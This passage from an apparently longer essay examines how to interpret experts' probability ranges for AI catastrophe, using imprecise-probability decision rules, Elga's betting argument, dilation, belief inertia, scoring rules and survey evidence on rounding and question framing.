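The differences matter most when someone has to act. Suppose a precaution costs 30 and would certainly prevent a loss of 100. If the probability of the loss is p, the average loss without the precaution is 100p, so the precaution is worth buying when p is above 30%.

| | p = 10% | p = 50% | p = 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected cost with the precaution | 30 | 30 | 30 |
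| Expected cost without it | 10 | 50 | 90 |

With a range of 10 to 90%, skipping the precaution is best at 10% and buying it is best at 90%. Levi's rule, E-admissibility, permits any option that is best according to at least one probability function in the set, so it permits both. Steele's *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from "risk-averse" preferences* (2007) explains that Levi lets people break such ties by considering security, which means comparing the worst result of each option. The worst result is a loss of 30 with the precaution and 100 without it, so security favours buying it.

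Maximin expected utility compares the options by their worst expected results. Under this rule you would buy the precaution, because the worst expected result is 30 with it and 90 without it. Troffaes's *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) likens this rule to playing against an opponent who picks whichever probability in the set hurts you most. Some people prefer the opposite rule, which compares best expected results. Under that rule you would skip the precaution, because the best expected result is 10 without it, which is lower than the 30 with it.

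A midpoint rule replaces the range with 50% and also recommends buying. But it agrees with maximin only because this precaution is fairly cheap:

| Cost of the precaution | E-admissibility | Maximin | Midpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | buy | buy | buy |
| 30 | either | buy | buy |
| 60 | either | buy | skip |
| 95 | skip | skip | skip |

In this kind of choice, "10 to 90%" leads to the same decision as "90%" under maximin, and the same decision as "50%" under the midpoint rule. A range of 40 to 60% would also lead to the same decision under the midpoint rule, because the width of a range doesn't affect its midpoint. The midpoint also may not be the speaker's best guess. When Lyon asked 350 people for both a range and a best guess on 30 questions about future events, averages of the midpoints had a squared error about 3% higher than averages of the best guesses, with the same weights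 for each person.

E-admissibility still rules out some options. Suppose we add a half-measure that costs 18 and halves the loss, for an expected cost of 18 + 50p. It beats the full precaution when p is below 24% and beats doing nothing when p is above 36%, so it never beats both at the same p, and E-admissibility forbids it. Another rule, maximality, allows it, because maximality rejects an option only if a single alternative is better under every probability function in the set. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, compare both rules with maximin and note that all three reduce to ordinary expected utility when the set has only one member.

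If someone has a sharp credence but can't state it exactly, "either" is the wrong entry in the table. Unless their credence equals the break-even point, one of the two options is better given that credence, though they can't tell which. In *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* (2015), Rinard offers another view of genuine credal sets, on which an act's permissibility is indeterminate when the functions disagree about it.

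Sometimes every probability in the set leads to the same answer. In Gowers's calculation, for example, the expected number of lives saved is the same whatever the starting risk.

### What the expert would have to do

The credal reading is true of Leike only if his indecision shows up in his choices as well as his words. Suppose he can't choose between a ticket that pays $100 if humanity survives and one that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads, and the coin ticket's prize is then raised to $101. If he had a sharp credence of 50%, he would now prefer the coin ticket. If he has a credal set running from 10 to 90%, he should still have no preference, because the coin ticket is better under every probability function in the set only when its prize exceeds $180.

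He would also need to keep a wide gap between his buying and selling prices after thinking it over, and the gap would have to come from his beliefs about AI. People may also refuse bets because they dislike gambling or suspect that whoever offers the bet knows something they don't. Such suspicion can produce Ellsberg's pattern even in someone with sharp credences.

Pressing the expert for one number doesn't settle the question either. If Leike replied "fine, 50%", he might be revealing a credence he had all along, or just picking a number to satisfy the interviewer. The philosopher Mark Kaplan pointed out that people who are forced to name a number don't necessarily have a reason for that number. We would learn more from whether Leike then used the 50%, for instance by buying survival tickets at $45 and selling them at $55.

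An offhand remark contains almost none of this information. Speakers rarely name betting prices, explain how they would choose between precautions, or say whether they find some numbers in the range more plausible than others. Someone who says "10 to 90%" might have a credal set, or might have a sharp credence of 40% and want to sound modest.

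## Arguments for and against holding a range of credences

Leike's "10 to 90%" might describe his beliefs perfectly, but he might still be mistaken to hold a range of credences. Philosophers have disagreed since at least the 1970s about whether a credal set can be the right response to thin evidence.

### Evidence that favours no number

A stranger on the street starts pulling things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How confident should you be that the next object is toothpaste? The philosopher Adam Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, uses this example to introduce a view he rejects, and 18%, 54% and 91% do all seem arbitrary. The case for a range has two premises:

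1. Your beliefs should be no more definite than your evidence.
2. Some evidence doesn't favour any one number over its neighbours.

If both are true, a person who has only such evidence shouldn't have a sharp credence. Even with unlimited computing power, they would have no reason to say 54%.

If you get a sharp credence by treating all the possibilities evenly, the result depends on how you describe them. Suppose all you know is that superintelligence is between 1 and 10 years away. If you spread your confidence evenly over the years, there is a 50% chance that it arrives within 5.5 years. You could equally say that researchers cover between a tenth of the distance and all of it each year. If you spread your confidence evenly over those speeds, the chance of arrival within 5.5 years is 91%. Chandler's *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* counts this kind of conflict as perhaps the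 hardest problem for sharp credences. A credal set can contain both of these distributions, and all others, so someone who uses one doesn't have to choose among them.

Elga thinks a rational person has one sharp credence, but he doesn't insist that the evidence determines which one. Two experts with the same evidence could then have credences of 20% and 40% in AI catastrophe and both be rational. This may well be true of AI researchers who have read the same papers and still disagree. But then something besides the evidence determined their credences, which is hard to reconcile with premise 1.

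Weatherson (2016), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, supports ranges for a different reason. There are problems that probably no method of forming beliefs will get right, yet a person with sharp credences has to be certain beforehand of getting them right. Weatherson argues that credal sets let people avoid this overconfidence.

### Elga's two bets

Elga's objection concerns how a person with a range of credences would act. In his example, H can be any claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Somebody offers you bet A and, immediately after you decide whether to take it, bet B. You know from the start that you will be offered both, you care only about money, and you learn nothing about H between the two offers.

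| | H is true | H is false | Worth taking if the probability of H is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 | below 60% |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 | above 40% |
| Both bets | win $5 | win $5 | anything |

You don't have to take both bets. Someone who is nearly sure of H should take only B. But if you decline both, you get nothing when you could have taken both and gained a certain $5. Nobody with a sharp credence would decline both, because A is worth taking if your credence in H is below 60%, B is worth taking if it is above 40%, and every number meets at least one of these conditions.

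Now suppose your range for H is 10 to 80%. As p rises across that range, Bet A's expected value, 15 − 25p dollars, falls from a gain of $12.50 to a loss of $5, and Bet B's, 25p − 10 dollars, rises from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. Each bet has a positive expected value under some functions in your set and a negative one under others, so E-admissibility seems to let you decline A and then decline B.

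Narrower ranges have the same problem with other bets. Say Hinton's range for some smaller AI disaster is 10 to 20%. Bet A now loses $84 if the disaster happens and wins $16 otherwise, which breaks even at a probability of 16%. Bet B wins $86 if the disaster happens and loses $14 otherwise, which breaks even at 14%. Taking both bets guarantees a $2 gain, yet he could decline both.

Elga's argument is that credal sets need a rule for acting on them, and that no rule is acceptable:

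- Permissive rules, such as E-admissibility, let people decline both bets.
- The midpoint rule makes them take at least one, but it also fixes an exact price. If the evidence about the toothpaste is too thin for a credence of 45%, it is also too thin to make a $100 ticket worth exactly $45.
- A rule on which choices narrow the range would make anyone who declines bet A more confident of H, and therefore willing to take B. By the same logic, putting on a raincoat should make you more confident that it will rain.
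- A rule that tells people to plan ahead, or to judge the sequence of choices as a whole, treats identical choices differently. Someone who has declined A and someone who was never in a position to take it face exactly the same gains and losses from B, yet only one of them may decline it.

Maximin is an exception. Elga conceded in his *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) that a person who follows it and thinks ahead will take both bets. If they have already taken A, adding B guarantees $5, while stopping there has a worst expected result of −$5, so they will take B. If they have declined A, taking B has a worst expected result of −$7.50, so they will decline that too. Knowing this, they take A, because it leads to $5 and declining it leads to nothing. Chandler proves that maximin passes this test for any range, provided people are sure that they will stay rational,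 keep their beliefs about H and remember what they chose, but E-admissibility fails the test even under these conditions.

Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, objects that people who hold a range of credences can't think ahead like this. Somebody with a range of 10 to 80% for rain might or might not buy a $1 ticket on rain for 45 cents, depending on their mood. If they can't predict whether they will take bet B, they can't use that prediction to decide whether to take bet A. This fairly describes people who waver, but it is less clearly true of someone who has just taken A and can lock in $5 by taking B.

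A more radical reply is that declining both bets can be rational. Levi accepted this consequence of his theory, and Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga assumes too much about how choices at different times must fit together. Elga admits he has no argument against people who see nothing wrong with declining both, and can only ask them to imagine the case vividly. A person torn between two careers might also turn down a series of offers that would have left them better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that reasoning like Elga's would show that no two goods are ever incomparable, which seems too strong.

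The dispute resumed in July 2026, when a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *subjective probabilities should be sharp*, shared Elga's paper and agreed with it. This mattered in practice because some people use ranges to argue that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer one action over another. In the discussion, one user said that for a match between two unknown teams, they would refuse 2:1 odds on either team alone but would take both bets if they knew both were on offer. This seems right and doesn't require a sharp credence, but a person with a range has to consider the two bets together, which E-admissibility alone doesn't require.

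### A coin toss that widens a belief

Maximin also has a drawback, which a puzzle by the philosopher Roger White (2010) helps to show. In a version about AI, an oracle knows whether doom is coming. She writes the true answer, "doom" or "no doom", on the heads side of a fair coin and the false answer on the tails side. She paints the coin so that you can read the words but can't tell heads from tails. Then she tosses it, and it lands with "doom" facing up. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

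Before you looked, the answer was exactly 50%. Now the coin is heads if doom is coming and tails if it isn't. Let x be your credence in doom. "Doom" faces up if doom is coming and the coin lands heads (probability 0.5x), or if doom isn't coming and the coin lands tails (probability 0.5(1 − x)). So

P(heads | "doom" faces up) = 0.5x / (0.5x + 0.5(1 − x)) = x

If your credence in doom is 10 to 90%, your credence in heads is now also 10 to 90%. If "no doom" had landed face up, the formula would have given 1 − x, which also runs from 10 to 90%. Philosophers call this widening dilation. White found it absurd that you would start with a sharp 50% for a coin you know to be fair and then become less certain by looking at it, whatever you see.

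His objection relies on a principle called Reflection, under which you should believe now what you expect to believe later. If you know you will soon have a range of 10 to 90% for heads, you should have that range already. But the coin is fair, so your credence should be 50%.

Joyce replies that the word on the coin is relevant to heads for everyone except a person at exactly 50% on doom. A person with a range has no settled view about which way it points. The committee members show this:

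| Member's credence in doom | Heads, before looking | Heads, if "doom" faces up | Heads, if "no doom" faces up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 50% | 90% | 10% |

The two words produce the same range but reverse the members' credences within it, and each member's later credences average to 50%, as Reflection requires. On Joyce's view, the apparent contradiction comes from looking only at the range and ignoring the set behind it. Topey, in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, objects that anyone who keeps Joyce's account has to give up Reflection. Gong and Meng, in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017), point out that anyone who uses credal sets has to choose an updating rule. The dilation arises when we apply Bayes' rule to each member separately.

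Joyce's reply explains the beliefs well enough, but the behaviour is still odd. Suppose you can pay $40 for a ticket that pays $100 if the coin landed heads. If you haven't looked at the coin, you buy the ticket for an expected gain of $10. If you have looked, your range for heads is 10 to 90%, so the worst expected result is a loss of $30, and under maximin you don't buy. You would therefore pay up to $10 to avoid looking. Someone with a sharp 30% credence in doom would want to look, because buying only when the coin showed "no doom", which would make heads 70% likely, would raise their expected gain from $10 to $15.

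In the errata, Elga mentions this willingness to pay to stay ignorant as a drawback of maximin. The drawback would be serious for AI policy, where much of the spending is on finding out more.

### Ranges that never narrow

Learning can also fail to change a range at all, which philosophers call belief inertia. Bayes' rule shifts every probability in the range by the same distance in log-odds, so a range that covers everything between 0 and 1 still does afterwards. If Altman's "greater than zero" were a complete description of his beliefs, no evidence short of certainty could narrow them.

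Hubinger's "more than 10%" would have this problem only at the top of its range. Reassuring evidence that divides the odds by 11 would lower the bottom from 10% to 1%, but no safety result, however strong, could lower the top from 100%. This is another reason to doubt that Hubinger was describing a complete credal set.

Inertia can also occur with ranges narrower than 0 to 100%. *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* considers a coin that lands heads either one-third or two-thirds of the time. The set contains two functions, each assigning a probability of 100% to one of those rates. If the coin lands heads 99 times in a row, the evidence favours two-thirds by a factor of 2⁹⁹, yet the range for the next toss is still one-third to two-thirds, because evidence can't change a probability that starts at 100%. Vallinder argues in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief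 Inertia* that the problem is widespread for people who admit every function compatible with their evidence.

Walley was unmoved by the extreme case. If you begin with a model of complete ignorance, he thought, you should expect to end with one. For practical use he proposed a set that excludes stubborn members, the imprecise Dirichlet model. Each member starts out as if they had already seen a small number s of trials, and the members differ only in the share t of those imaginary trials in which the event happened. After n real trials with k events, a member's probability for the next trial is

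(k + st) / (n + s)

Letting t run from 0 to 1 gives the lower and upper probabilities:

k / (n + s) and (k + s) / (n + s)

With no data, the range is 0 to 100%. After n trials its width is s/(n + s), so it shrinks as trials accumulate. *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard, 2006) retells Walley's example of a bag of marbles from which someone draws blue, green, blue, blue, green and red. The probability that the next marble is red is 12.5 to 37.5% with s = 2, and 14.3 to 28.6% with s = 1. If an event hasn't happened in ten trials, its probability on the next trial is 0 to 16.7% with s = 2.

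The model learns because the evidence has to outweigh only two imaginary trials, even for its most sceptical member. But nothing about the bag justifies using 2 rather than 1 or 50, or excluding someone who would need a thousand red marbles to change their mind. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes the dilemma. People adopted ranges so that their beliefs would reflect only the evidence, but they seem to need something beyond the evidence to escape inertia. In *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, Bradley (2022) treats the ability to learn from relevant evidence as a requirement of rationality in its own right. This would justify excluding the stubborn members, but it wouldn't determine s.

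Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, also worries that, with inertia, your final beliefs can depend on whether you thought of a possibility before or after you got the evidence. Two researchers with the same evidence who have thought of the same disasters could then end up with different ranges.

For AI catastrophe, it is hard to say what counts as a trial. Three full years have passed since the release of GPT-4 without a catastrophe. If each year is a trial, s = 2 gives a range of 0 to 40% for the next year. If each of, say, 200 new models is a trial, the range for the next model is 0 to 1%. If only the creation of a superintelligence counts, there have been no trials and the range is 0 to 100%. The statistical model also assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of disaster, whereas Hubinger thinks present systems are fairly safe and future ones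 may not be. However we count trials, the absence of extinction so far is weak evidence about its probability, because nobody would be alive to observe a record that included it.

### Scoring a range for accuracy

Some philosophers think a belief is rational because of how close it can be expected to come to the truth. A common measure of closeness penalizes a credence q by (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. Someone with a credence of 30% expects a penalty of 0.21 + (q − 0.3)² for reporting q, which is smallest when q is 30%. Statisticians call a score like this strictly proper because, whatever their credence, people expect to do best only by reporting it.

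It is hard to extend such a score to ranges. Here are three ways to score "10 to 90%":

| Rule for scoring a range | Penalty, whether or not the event happens | Problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average the penalties of the two ends | 0.41 | a plain 50% gets 0.25 |
| Score the midpoint | 0.25 | a plain 50% gets the same |
| Score whichever end is closer to the truth | 0.01 | "0 to 100%" gets 0 |

Other scoring rules do no better. A rule gives a range one penalty if the event happens and another if it doesn't. If some sharp credence does at least as well as the range in both outcomes, the range has no advantage over a number. Otherwise, the range beats some sharp credence in both outcomes, and a person with that credence would score better by dishonestly reporting the range. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved more generally in 2012 that no strictly proper scoring rule for imprecise probabilities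 can give a single number as the score.

Miriam Schoenfield, who gave a simpler proof in 2017, concludes that people who care only about accuracy can't require anyone to have a range. In *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (2016), Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use the theorem against Joyce, because he had defended both credal sets and the idea that accuracy makes credences rational. They also propose a property, weaker than strict propriety, that a score for ranges can have. Other defenders of ranges could give each range a set of scores, one per committee member, instead of a single number. They could also deny that accuracy is all that matters, which fits their original argument better because it was about respecting the evidence.

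The theorem implies that forecasting tournament organisers who rank people by a single score can't reward them for reporting a range honestly in the way they can for reporting a single probability honestly.

### One number and its resilience

A rival proposal is to be modest in a different way, by giving one number and saying how resilient it is. An expert might say "20%, but another day's thought could easily halve or double it". Replacing the 20% with "fairly unlikely" would throw information away, while the added clause warns listeners not to lean on it too heavily. The two parts have to fit together, since a person with a sharp credence can't expect it to rise or fall on average. This expert must think halving is twice as likely as doubling:

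2/3 × 10% + 1/3 × 40% = 20%

Resilience helps people decide whether to wait and learn more. Suppose a precaution costs 30 and prevents a loss of 100. For an expert who gives the loss a 30% probability, buying the precaution and skipping it are equally good. Now suppose a study is equally likely to move the expert to 10% or 50%. At 10% they would skip the precaution, for an expected loss of 10, and at 50% they would pay the 30. The average is 20, so the study is worth up to 10. If it could only move them to 28% or 32%, it would be worth at most 1.

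A person who reports beliefs this way will take at least one of Elga's bets, never pays to avoid information in the coin puzzle, can learn from evidence, and can be scored for accuracy. Some philosophers also claim that this approach can do everything credal sets were supposed to do. They think that if you don't know whether your evidence supports 10% or 90%, you should be uncertain about what to believe and spread your confidence over the candidate probabilities, which gives you a second-order probability.

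Someone could justify betting on the fair coin rather than the unknown one by changing the decision rule to favour resilient credences, but the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that this would depart from standard theory as much as credal sets do. Precise credences can also mislead in conversation, because an unrounded "12.4%" suggests expertise that the speaker may not have.

The deeper objection is that the expert still has to come up with the 20% figure. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, asks whether we should always be able to call one outcome more likely than another, less likely or exactly as likely, or should sometimes answer "none of the above". An expert with a sharp credence can say whether doom is more likely than drawing a red ball from an urn with 37 red balls and 63 white ones, even if their answer could easily change tomorrow. Someone with a range of 10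 to 90% can't, and that may be the honest position if the evidence really doesn't settle the comparison.

Leike could adopt the rival proposal by saying "50%, though a year's research might well move me to 10% or 90%". He would then have to say that doom is more likely than drawing the red ball.

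## A range as a rough report of one number

Leike may have had a single credence in mind rather than a credal set. Or perhaps he would have found one after a minute's thought, and said "10 to 90%" because he didn't care to be more exact in conversation. His credence would then be like the weight of Lyon's marble, which is exact even if a poor set of scales measures it only roughly. Recovering the credence from his statement would be a measurement problem, similar to ones survey researchers have worked on for decades.

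### From a credence to an answer

Write c for the speaker's credence and r for the number they would give before rounding it. A simple model is:

log-odds of r = log-odds of c + b + e

Here b is systematic bias and e is random error. The speaker then rounds r and states the result.

Bias covers anything that would push the answer in the same direction every time, such as the question's wording, the choice of scale, or a wish to sound responsible in front of an audience. Random error covers anything that would make the same person answer differently on another day. The model uses log-odds because an error of a given size should move a probability by fewer percentage points near 0 or 100% than in the middle. An error of 0.7 doubles the odds, which turns 1% into 2% and 50% into 67%.

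Small errors can add up. Take a speaker whose credence is 4%:

| Step | Log-odds | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credence | −3.2 | 4% |
| Add a bias of 0.5 | −2.7 | 6.4% |
| Add a random error of 0.4 | −2.3 | 9.3% |
| Round to the nearest 5% | | 10% |

The listener hears a number two and a half times the speaker's credence, although the speaker was sincere.

Christiano has said he might answer 33%, 50% or 66% depending on the day, which gives a rough idea of how large random error can be. Neighboring answers are about 0.7 apart in log-odds. If Hubinger's answers vary as much, a credence of 10% could come out as 5% on one day and 18% on another.

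You can't tell from a single answer how much of it is error. Asking the same person again a month later would give some idea of the random part, provided they had forgotten their first answer. Bias is harder to detect. Researchers can randomly assign people to two versions of a question, but this shows only how far apart the two sets of answers are, and both could be wrong. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that everyone shares. If 25 people each have random errors of about 0.7, the error in their average is only about 0.14, but a shared bias of 0.5 is still 0.5.

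### Rounding

The economists Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari define rounding as reporting one value whenever the real number lies in some interval (*Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, 2010). For instance, if people round to the nearest 5%, an answer of 5% can mean anything from 2.5% to 7.5% (*Rationalizing Rational Expectations*, 2020).

Rounding loses more information near 0% than near 50%. For someone who rounds to the nearest 5%, "50%" covers 0.2 units of log-odds and "5%" covers 1.2. "0%" covers everything below 2.5%, a range with no lower limit in log-odds, so someone whose estimate is 2% and someone whose estimate is one in a million would both say zero. Either might instead say 5%, because zero sounds dogmatic.

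Listeners usually don't know whether a speaker rounds to the nearest 1, 5 or 10%. Manski and Molinari inferred how people round from their other answers in the Health and Retirement Study, a large survey that asks older Americans for the percent chance of many future events. Someone whose other answers include 37% and 62% evidently uses the whole scale, so their 50% probably means about 50%. If all of a person's answers are multiples of ten, 50% could mean 45 to 55%. If all of them are 0, 50 or 100%, it could mean 25 to 75%.

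Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, refined the method. They infer each person's rounding separately for each subject and each part of the scale, then replace each answer with the interval of probabilities that would round to it. They separate subjects because people round differently when they think about their health, their money and the wider economy. An AI researcher's election forecasts might therefore be a poor guide to how they round p(doom).

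Hinton's figures for AI catastrophe have been 10%, 20% and "more than 50%", so his 10% probably covers at least 5 to 15%. The method can overstate precision, though, because a person's random error can be far larger than the steps in which they report. Christiano's figures include 7%, 11% and 46%, which would classify him as someone who rounds to the nearest 1% and turn his 11% into 10.5 to 11.5%, a much more precise estimate than he claimed.

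Clements (2021), in *Rounding Behaviour of Professional Macro-Forecasters*, found that American economists clearly rounded their probabilities of a decline in the economy. They rounded their inflation and unemployment forecasts only modestly, with little sign that they rounded more when they felt less certain. So a round number isn't good evidence that the speaker is unsure.

### Giving people the option of a range

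People might round to keep a conversation simple, or because they have no more exact belief to report. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2019), in *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, tried to distinguish these reasons with extra questions in the 2016 Health and Retirement Study. They asked people without dementia for their percent chance of developing it one day, then asked whether the answer was exact or rounded. Interviewers let people who had rounded answer again without rounding, and told them they could give a range if they were uncertain.

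The 1,255 usable responses came out like this:

| Response | Share |
| --- | --- |
| First number was exact | 35% |
| First number was rounded, and the person then gave a single unrounded number | 14% |
| Person gave a range or was unsure of the chances | 47% |
| Unclear | 4% |

Only about 7% of people volunteered a range in reply to the first question, so many of those who gave a single number probably had a range in mind that nobody asked about. The median range was 20 percentage points wide. About one in ten was at least 80 points wide, like Leike's.

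The first answers were also less reliable than they looked. Roughly 30% of the people who gave a range left their own first number outside it. The first answers tended to be higher than the second ones for small probabilities and lower for large ones. In the model, this is a bias towards the middle of the scale. If AI researchers have the same bias, one who says "5%" in passing might settle on 2% after a second question.

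All this assumes that the second answer is the true belief. Giustinelli and colleagues think the assumption is reasonable but can't check it, and some people may have changed their minds when the interviewer asked again. Explicitly offering a range could also have encouraged people to give one. Someone with a sharp credence that they can't easily put into words would accept the offer as readily as someone with a credal set, so the 47% could include both.

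Still, the survey counts against the simplest version of the rough-report reading, in which people know their number and round it for convenience, because only 14% clearly did that.

Some people estimated the chance that they would buy long-term care insurance, first in general and then supposing they knew whether they would get dementia. They gave ranges much less often the second time, so much of the vagueness in their first answers apparently came from uncertainty about dementia. An AI researcher's range might likewise shrink if the question specified whether anybody builds superintelligence.

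### "Fifty-fifty"

An answer of 50% may not be a probability. When Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin listened to people think aloud while answering probability questions, many used "fifty-fifty" to express uncertainty rather than a number, according to Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*. People who answer 50% are also more likely than others to explain that they have no idea or that nobody can know the chances.

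Bruine de Bruin and Carman tested a remedy on 5,366 Dutch adults, who answered questions about their health. One group typed in a number, and another clicked on a line running from 0 to 100%. Among the typed answers, 31% were exactly 0, 50 or 100%, compared with 5% of the clicks. Part of that difference arose because the computer recorded clicks to two decimal places. After rounding to whole numbers, the shares were 32% and 15%. Most of the remaining difference came from fewer answers of 0%, while the share of 50% answers fell by only about four percentage points. The clicked answers matched people's health and behaviour at least as well as the typed ones, so the added variation wasn't just random.

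The dementia survey gives less support to the idea that 50% means "no idea". Of the people whose first answer was 50%, 28% said it was exact. About 48% switched to a range, hardly more than in the whole sample, and their ranges were no wider than other people's. A listener therefore can't tell from an answer of 50% alone whether the speaker has no idea.

Counting shrugs as probabilities can distort an average. If nine people say 2% and a tenth says "fifty-fifty" because they have no idea, the average is 6.8%. Asking about a narrower event can reveal a shrug. Someone who really thinks extinction by 2100 is 50% likely should give a lower number for extinction by 2036, but someone with no idea may say "fifty-fifty" again. Leike's range is centred on 50%, so it could also be a shrug.

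### What rounding throws away

If people's numbers were mostly noise, listeners could round them heavily without losing much accuracy. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to lead, collected enough data to check this. From 2011 to 2015, 1,832 people made 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions, mostly about world politics. The table shows how much the average squared error grows when each forecast is rounded to the midpoint of its bin.

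| Number of equal bins | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 1.9% | 40% |
| 3 | 12% | 236% |
| 2 | 31% | 562% |

The superforecasters' losses look large partly because their original errors were so small. A 2% forecast for something that doesn't happen gets a penalty of 0.0004. Rounding that forecast to 16.7%, the midpoint of the lowest third, raises the penalty to 0.028, about 70 times as much. A few questions with very small errors can therefore dominate the average. On the median question, the superforecasters lost 10%, 55% and 142%. Untrained people working alone lost only about 6% on average with three bins.

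Skilled forecasters can evidently distinguish a 2% chance from a 15% chance. But they made these forecasts an average of 76 days before the questions closed, and they later learned the outcomes. Hubinger has had no such feedback on human extinction, so the result doesn't show that he can distinguish a 10% chance of it from a 5% or 20% chance.

### The midpoint of a range

Someone who reads a range as a rough report of one number might use its midpoint, but the midpoint depends on the scale. For "5 to 50%", the ordinary midpoint is 27.5%. On the log-odds scale, the ends are −2.94 and 0, and their midpoint is −1.47, which converts back to 18.7%.

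| Range | Midpoint in probability | Midpoint in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 to 20% | 15% | 14.3% |
| 10 to 25% | 17.5% | 16.1% |
| 5 to 50% | 27.5% | 18.7% |
| 10 to 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 0 to 10% | 5% | none |
| 10 to 100% | 55% | none |

The choice hardly matters for narrow ranges or ranges centred on 50%, but it matters a lot for Aaronson's "5 to 50%", if that range stands for a single credence at all.

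"0 to 10%" has no log-odds midpoint because the log-odds of zero are minus infinity. An analyst could replace the zero with a small number, but the result depends on which one:

| Replace 0 with | Midpoint in log-odds |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.01% | 0.3% |

The midpoint changes by a factor of ten depending on whether "0" is read as 1% or 0.01%, and the speaker probably never thought about which they meant. "More than 10%" has the same problem at the upper end if it means 10 to 100%.

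The measurement model is a reason to use log-odds, since it rests on the assumption that errors are equally likely in either direction on that scale. But people may well think in percentage points when they choose the ends of a range, in which case the assumption might not hold. Asking them for a best guess avoids the problem.

### How the question changes the answer

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the experts' median forecast for human extinction caused by AI was 3%. The organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, who answered in percentages and gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample saw ten comparisons, including a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and then filled in the X in "1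 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

The AI figure fell by a factor of 600,000, or about 13 units in log-odds, which is three times the width of Leike's range. Neither answer looks like a considered belief. Under the new one, AI extinction this century is a third as likely as a particular baby becoming president, while people may have chosen 2% just because it feels small on a percentage scale. The organisers changed the format and added the comparisons at the same time, so we can't tell how much each contributed. A cleaner experiment would also give some people percentages with the lightning example, and others odds with everyday examples such as rolling a five.

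A shift this large is hard to explain with the measurement model, which treats bias as a distortion of a credence that people already have. If changing the format can lower the typical answer by a factor of 600,000, many respondents probably had no credence about AI extinction and made one up based on what was in the question.

AI researchers' answers also depend on the wording, though much less in the evidence so far. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 of them and asked different groups different questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

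| Cause and deadline in the question | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no deadline | 10% | 19.4% |

The deadline lowered the mean a little, as it should. The medians didn't move, perhaps because so many people round to 5%. The answers in the third row should be no higher than the others, since losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could ruin humanity. They were higher, probably because naming a mechanism made the danger easier to imagine.

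Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey because he thought many questions assumed the doomers' perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether AI researchers are worried about extinction. If Dietterich is right about the framing, the answers share a bias. A separate problem is that only about 14% of the roughly 20,000 people invited took part, so even a perfect measurement of their credences could misrepresent the rest.

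Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, used a coarser format. They surveyed an audience at Harvard in March 2026, before and after an hour-long event about Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They borrowed the first AI Impacts question but told people to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, and they offered seven bins, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median rose from the 40–60% bin to the 60–80% bin, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

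The mean of 50.5% is about what random picks would produce, since the midpoints of the seven bins average exactly 50%. This doesn't show that anyone picked at random, and people who attend a talk with that title are likely to be worried already. But the scale made high answers easy to give, because five of the seven bins lie above 20% and the lowest puts 4% together with 1 in 30 million.

The increase after the event is less likely to come from the bins, because the audience saw the same ones both times. People may have found the arguments convincing, which would be a change in c in the model, or felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard, which would be a change in b.

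Experts might be less sensitive to all this than the public. Many had settled views about AI risk before anybody surveyed them, and superforecasters are used to handling small probabilities. The Harvard data partly fit this idea. Among people who had heard or read a great deal about the topic, 75% chose the same bin before and after an hour of argument, compared with 40% of those who had heard only a little. None of the ten self-described experts moved up, and two moved down. But people who resist argument may still be sensitive to a change of format.

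Experts could be less sensitive to the format than the public and still be very sensitive to it. The tournament's organisers tried the odds format only on the public. If it reduced the experts' 3% by a factor of 1,000 instead of 600,000, the result would be about 1 in 33,000. An expert who has been saying "10%" for years would probably give the same answer in any format, but the percentage scale may have helped to produce that 10% originally.

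### Five levels of harm

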